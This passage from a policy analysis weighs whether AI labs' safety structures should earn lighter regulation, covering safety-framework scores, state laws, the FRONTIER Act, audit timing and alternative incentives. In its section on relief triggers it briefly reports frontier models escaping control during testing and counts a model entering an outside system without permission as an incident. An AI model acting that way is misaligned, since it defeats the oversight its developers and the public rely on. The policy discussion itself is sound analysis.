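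Safety frameworks, in which companies describe how they will manage severe risks, give more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

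The widest gap was in risk governance, where the median score was 20% but a company combining the best practices would score 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. The frameworks often left unclear who could veto a decision, and used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

These scores measure what companies promise, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may differ from what they do. They also acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Low scores are more informative than high ones, since a company that leaves internal audit out of its framework has not publicly committed to it, whatever it does in private, while a high score could reflect either good practice or good drafting. Anthropic's score also predates its February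 2026 decision to drop the promise to pause.

California's SB 53 gives some of these promises legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allowing fines of up to $1 million per violation. But Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a company that could be fined for breaking its own promise has a reason to keep the promise vague. If high scores also brought lighter regulation, companies would hire people to write frameworks that scored well.

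Unlike these two measures, decision records would give officials evidence of conduct. But labs would write the records themselves, at least until an outside supervisor could inspect them, and the proposal is untested. Commercial governance ratings drew on far more data and were still poor at predicting companies' problems. A regulator should therefore use any of these measures to choose what to investigate, not to award relief automatically.

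### Which features could justify relief

Of the ten features, only standing access for outside evaluators could support regulatory relief on its own, and only from duties where the evaluators can check compliance themselves. The lab should not choose or pay the evaluators, and they should be free to report to the regulator. If the lab ended or narrowed their access, the relief should lapse automatically.

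A safety committee's power to stop a release, internal audit, protected whistleblowing and decision records could together support lighter regulation, though none would be enough alone. Auditors and whistleblowers can bring problems to the committee, and the records let officials see how it responds. A committee with a long record of changing company decisions might justify lighter regulation than a new one with the same written powers.

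A trust's power to elect directors should also be combined with financially disinterested trustees and strict limits on overrides. Disinterested trustees can do little if others can easily overrule them, and trustees who are protected from being overruled could do harm if they have money at stake. Even this combination mainly addresses conflicts of interest, so a regulator should also require a working safety committee or outside evaluators before granting relief from a safety duty.

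PBC status, ordinary purpose clauses and profit caps should not earn relief, whether alone or combined with other features. OpenAI's mission-only rule is a partial exception, because it could strengthen a committee that was already doing its job. A regulator should still ask to be notified when a lab gives up any of these features, since that may be an early sign that the lab's priorities have changed.

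## What relief could cover, and the alternatives to it

A lab with well-verified safety features could still receive the wrong kind of relief. If officials let it file one report a year instead of two, they can ask for the skipped report later, but they may never learn that its safeguards failed if they let it stop reporting incidents.

### Ranking the duties

The duties below run from the least harmful to relax to the most harmful.

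| Duty | What the public loses if officials relax it | Can officials recover it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and filing frequency | Current information, or nothing if another agency has it | Usually |
| Prescribed test design | Results that officials can compare between labs | Partly, by repeating the tests |
| Frequent audits | Early discovery of faults | Partly, from the lab's records |
| Review before release | The last chance to stop a dangerous model | Not once outsiders have copies |
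| Incident reporting | Knowledge that a safeguard failed | Only if someone else reveals it |
| Liability | Compensation, and a reason to prevent harms that no rule foresaw | Not for harm already done |

McDonnell and Rozenshtein's example, more freedom in designing safety tests, is one of the safer kinds of relief. Labs often know better than officials how their models might fail, and a fixed test goes out of date. But nobody can compare labs that all use different tests, so a regulator could keep a short set of common tests and let qualifying labs design the rest.

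Less frequent audits delay the discovery of faults. A fault that starts at a random moment goes undetected, on average, for half the gap between audits. Moving from six-monthly to annual audits lengthens the average delay from three months to six, and a frontier developer might release another model or two in that time.

Incident reports matter more than pre-release reviews because other checks depend on them. Officials use the reports to decide when to inspect, and other labs learn from them about weaknesses they may share.

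One argument for ranking liability lower is that a court cannot collect more than a company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit may do little to prevent the worst disasters. But relaxing liability would leave the victims of smaller failures without compensation.

### Duplicate duties and real checks

Relief could be limited to removing duplicate work, with every check that would reveal a failure kept in place. Any entry test will admit some careless labs, and a regulator can correct that mistake only if it still finds out what those labs do.

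States could save labs work without losing information by sharing incident reports. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents. Illinois will give them 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. Both states could accept a single report filed by the shorter deadline.

However, this rule leaves little to offer as a reward. If a duty only duplicates another, every lab should be free of it, including labs with no trust or safety committee. The rule is also too strict if officials take it literally. A twelfth audit in one year might reveal something the other eleven missed, but it would rarely be worth the cost.

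Advocates can answer that a lab's structure sometimes makes a useful check redundant, which supports narrow relief for labs with that structure. If independent evaluators work inside a lab all year and repeat its safety tests, a separate audit of whether the lab ran those tests adds little. At a lab without such evaluators, the same audit may be the only outside check.

### The rules at the end of 2026

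None of the main rules on frontier AI makes a company's duties depend on who owns or controls it.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Do they cover internal governance? | Relief for corporate structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, in the published safety framework | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes, in the published safety framework | None |
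| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027; audits from 2028 | Yes, in the published safety framework | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Yes, mainly through the code | None |
| US federal testing before release | Voluntary on paper | No published criteria | None known |

The three state laws follow the same template. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe the internal governance that ensures staff follow it. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to adopt such a law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies mandatory independent audits as the Illinois law's most notable addition. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

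These audits could give officials better evidence about a lab's governance than the lab's own description. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees them as a shift from making companies document their safety processes to making them show that the processes work. But a lab with an excellent safety committee will face the same annual audit as a lab with a poor one.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to make specific people responsible for managing these risks, including at board level, and to give them enough resources. In return, they can expect less administrative work than companies that prove compliance another way. Small companies can also get relief by using simpler procedures.

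Federal testing is harder to classify. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. But the same month, the administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI faced these measures even though they are the two labs with the most unusual safety structures.

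### What the FRONTIER Act offers

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill in committee in September, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes first.

The bill sets duties by the developer's size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also need a safety framework and an annual audit of whether it followed that framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether its safety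 practices were adequate.

Auditors would have to assess a lab's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety had real authority. Verifiers would also assess its governance. A good result would not reduce any of the lab's duties.

The bill focuses less on who controls the lab. A publicly traded developer would have to name only those who own at least half of it. Anthropic might therefore name nobody in its statement, even though the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors.

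The bill gives immunity from lawsuits to the verifiers rather than the labs. If a model that a licensed verifier had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might enter a business in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But a verifier that cannot be sued for negligence has less reason to be thorough. The main check on this is that a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and the lab had failed to fix it.

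Labs would benefit from preemption, under which federal law overrides state law. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Labs would get this protection without having to earn it, even if they broke the federal rules.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends this part of the bill because conflicting state rules could force companies to build separate products. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that preemption would start at once and never expire, while a market for verifiers would take years to develop. It also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

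ARI's own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, handles duplication more carefully. Complying with a federal duty would satisfy a state duty only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. Labs would avoid duplicate work, and states could still require more than federal law does.

### Why ARI opposes immunity for compliance

Under ARI's plan, passing an examination would never give a developer immunity, a safe harbour (protection from liability for companies that meet set conditions) or a presumption that it had acted properly. ARI's opposition is easier to understand given its wider argument that the three leading developers have each retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments, and that no existing law requires their practices to be adequate. Immunity could therefore protect a lab that followed a weak framework perfectly,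 even when the framework's weakness hurt someone.

ARI is more flexible about verifiers. It would consider limited protection for them while government examiners do the same work, and would reduce that protection as the public comes to depend on the verifiers alone.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed letting AI labs volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government had authorised. If a body certified that a lab met a heightened standard of care, the lab would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users who misused its models. Several bodies would compete, so that regulators could learn which methods worked.

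A voluntary scheme has to offer labs something, and Ball's relief would depend on what a lab does rather than on its charter. But that relief would relax the duty at the bottom of the ranking. If a certifier missed a danger, people harmed by users who exploited it could lose their claim against the lab. OpenAI has not asked for such broad protection. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it rejects "blanket safe harbors", although it wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

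### One design, worked through

Suppose Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, with a full assessment of each very large developer every six months. It could then let the regulator require only one full assessment a year for labs that meet three conditions.

1. Evaluators chosen by the regulator work inside the lab all year. The lab pays for them through a fund that the regulator runs, and they can report to it directly.
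2. A safety committee can stop a release, and the lab sends the regulator a record of each important safety decision before acting on it.
3. People with no financial stake in the lab choose most of its directors, and the founders and staff cannot overrule them.

The relief would last two years and then expire unless the lab qualified again. The lab would still have to test models before release, protect them from theft, report incidents and answer for harm in court.

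Random audits would replace the missing assessment. The table shows how long a fault would last on average before someone found it, assuming it began at a random time and full assessments always caught it.

| Checks on the lab | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Two full assessments a year | 3 months |
| One a year, with no random audits | 6 months |
| One a year, plus random audits about every six months that always catch the fault | 3.4 months |
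| The same, but the random audits catch it half the time | 4.4 months |

With random audits, relief would add between about two and six weeks to the average delay. If it added six, the regulator could bring the average back to 3.4 months by doubling the number of audits, but that would use up more of the time relief was supposed to save. The resident evaluators might find some faults sooner, which is the main reason to think this relief could be safe.

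A serious incident would suspend the relief automatically, so the trigger would need careful wording. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model. OpenAI told California's investigators about more than 80 such cases during testing, so a lab that counted honestly might almost never have relief. A narrower trigger could cover theft of a model, serious harm to people, or a model entering an outside system without permission. Under that trigger, both OpenAI and Anthropic would have lost relief by the end of July 2026.

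The suspension should continue until the lab passes a new full assessment. The bill's emergency orders would lapse after 45 or 90 days unless officials acted again, which makes sense because those orders can halt work on a model. A suspension of relief doesn't need an expiry date because it only returns the lab to the ordinary rules.

No lab clearly qualifies today. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators permanent access but would need to make those promises binding. Anthropic's founders and employees can also overrule its trust.

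### Four alternatives

| Alternative | Which labs it reaches | Does it remove checks? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require the features of every frontier developer | All of them | No | Labs may comply in name only |
| License by charter | Only labs with an approved charter may operate | Not necessarily | Revoking a licence is drastic |
| Relief for conduct | Any lab with a good record | Yes | Records are short, and some failures are irreversible |
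| Procurement or tax rewards | Any lab that qualifies | Not if the reward is only money or contracts | The reward may be too small or reach the wrong labs |

Requiring every lab to adopt these features would reach the careless ones, which have the least reason to volunteer. A requirement suits outside evaluation better than trusts, because Alphabet could admit evaluators to Google DeepMind without giving up control of it. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to give verifiers prompt access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. If it became law, much of outside evaluation, the feature best suited to earning relief, would be compulsory, and a lab could earn relief only by offering more than the law required.

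Licensing by charter would put the most pressure on labs to adopt a safety-oriented structure. But a regulator that wrongly approved a charter would have endorsed a careless lab, and closing that lab later would disrupt every business that relied on its models. Licensing each model avoids some of these problems. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan, reports a June 2026 proposal by Anthropic for the government to test frontier models and block or reverse releases that fail. Such a test would apply equally to labs owned by a trust and by one billionaire.

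Relief for conduct would also treat labs alike, whatever their corporate structure. A regulator could shorten the next assessment of any lab that reported its own incidents and fixed the faults auditors found. A lab's record is better evidence of safety than its charter, but a lab might build a good record with weak models and then train a far more dangerous one. The relief should therefore end when a new model crosses a set level of capability.

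In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Arbel (2026) proposes rewarding safety with money, contracts and prestige. Labs could claim tax credits for safety research, and customers could claim them for using AI systems with a safety certificate. Arbel compares the research credit to the one American drug companies receive for work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed where they spent it. AI labs may need a similar push, since Arbel writes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1% to 2%.

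A tax credit has a great advantage over regulatory relief, because giving one to the wrong company costs the government money but doesn't stop any inspections. It also fits the argument that companies deserve help paying for good structures, even if those structures don't replace the regulator's work. But another of Arbel's proposals, an "AI Safety Charter", would combine preference in government contracts with "streamlined regulatory compliance". The streamlined compliance is regulatory relief and needs the same safeguards as any other.

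Arbel accepts that labs could relabel ordinary research as safety work, and proposes audits to prevent it. He also argues that labs already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so cheating for a modest subsidy would not be worth the damage to their reputation. He thinks public honours are harder to fake. His evidence for them includes OSHA's workplace programme, although its members' low injury rates may only reflect which worksites it admitted.

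### Conventional companies, newcomers and lobbying

The third condition in the worked design, disinterested control of the board, would exclude Google DeepMind and Meta however well they behaved. That is hard to justify, because the resident evaluators are the main reason the second assessment is unnecessary. Disinterested control adds some protection against managers who ignore the evaluators' findings, but a conventional company could offer another safeguard, such as a safety committee that management cannot dismiss. Accepting such substitutes would make the scheme fairer, and would base relief mainly on audited practice, with corporate structure playing a smaller part.

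Most newcomers would be too small for any of this to matter until they grew. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets as it reaches the frontier. If established labs had relief by then, the newcomer would face heavier requirements than they did. A young company can set up a trust more easily than an old one, but its safety committee has no track record. Officials could offer it a provisional year of relief, with extra random audits, so that it could build one.

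The size thresholds can also leave out a company that should be covered. The FRONTIER Act counts a lab as very large only if it meets both a spending threshold and a revenue threshold. King points out that a lab could spend far more than $10 billion before earning any revenue and still not count. He would apply the strictest duties to any lab that met either threshold.

Labs already help shape these definitions. Amendments to the Illinois bill clarified auditors' qualifications and the content of audits in response to concerns from Anthropic and others, according to the local radio station Rewind 93.5. Labs' advice can improve a law because they know how their systems work, but they would have more at stake if a definition also decided who received relief. There are so few labs that a clause about a trust that elects most directors would in effect refer to Anthropic, and one about a foundation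 committee that can halt releases would refer to OpenAI. Legislators could reduce this problem by defining what a safeguard must be able to do, without naming a legal form.

### Whether rivals would compete the structures away

Advocates can reply that these precautions would take too long. Good structures are expensive, and competition may lead companies to abandon them before regulators finish designing a perfect test. OpenAI gave up its profit cap to raise capital, and xAI dropped its benefit-corporation status. On this view, even imperfect relief is better than losing the safeguards that remain.

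Safe relief is probably worth too little to prevent this. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $120 million a day. If a full assessment cost a lab $20 million, skipping one would save the equivalent of about four hours of that revenue. Investors who wanted to remove a trust would probably not change their minds over that amount. Releasing a model several weeks before a rival could be worth far more, but a lab would gain that time by skipping the review that protects the public.

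Rules that bind every lab can reduce careful labs' competitive disadvantage more directly. ARI proposes federal standards that could rise when one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was practical, and that could never leave the public with less protection than before. A careful lab's rivals would then carry the same burden. But the lab might hesitate to try a new safeguard if success would make it compulsory, so regulators would need to let labs experiment and abandon measures that did not work.
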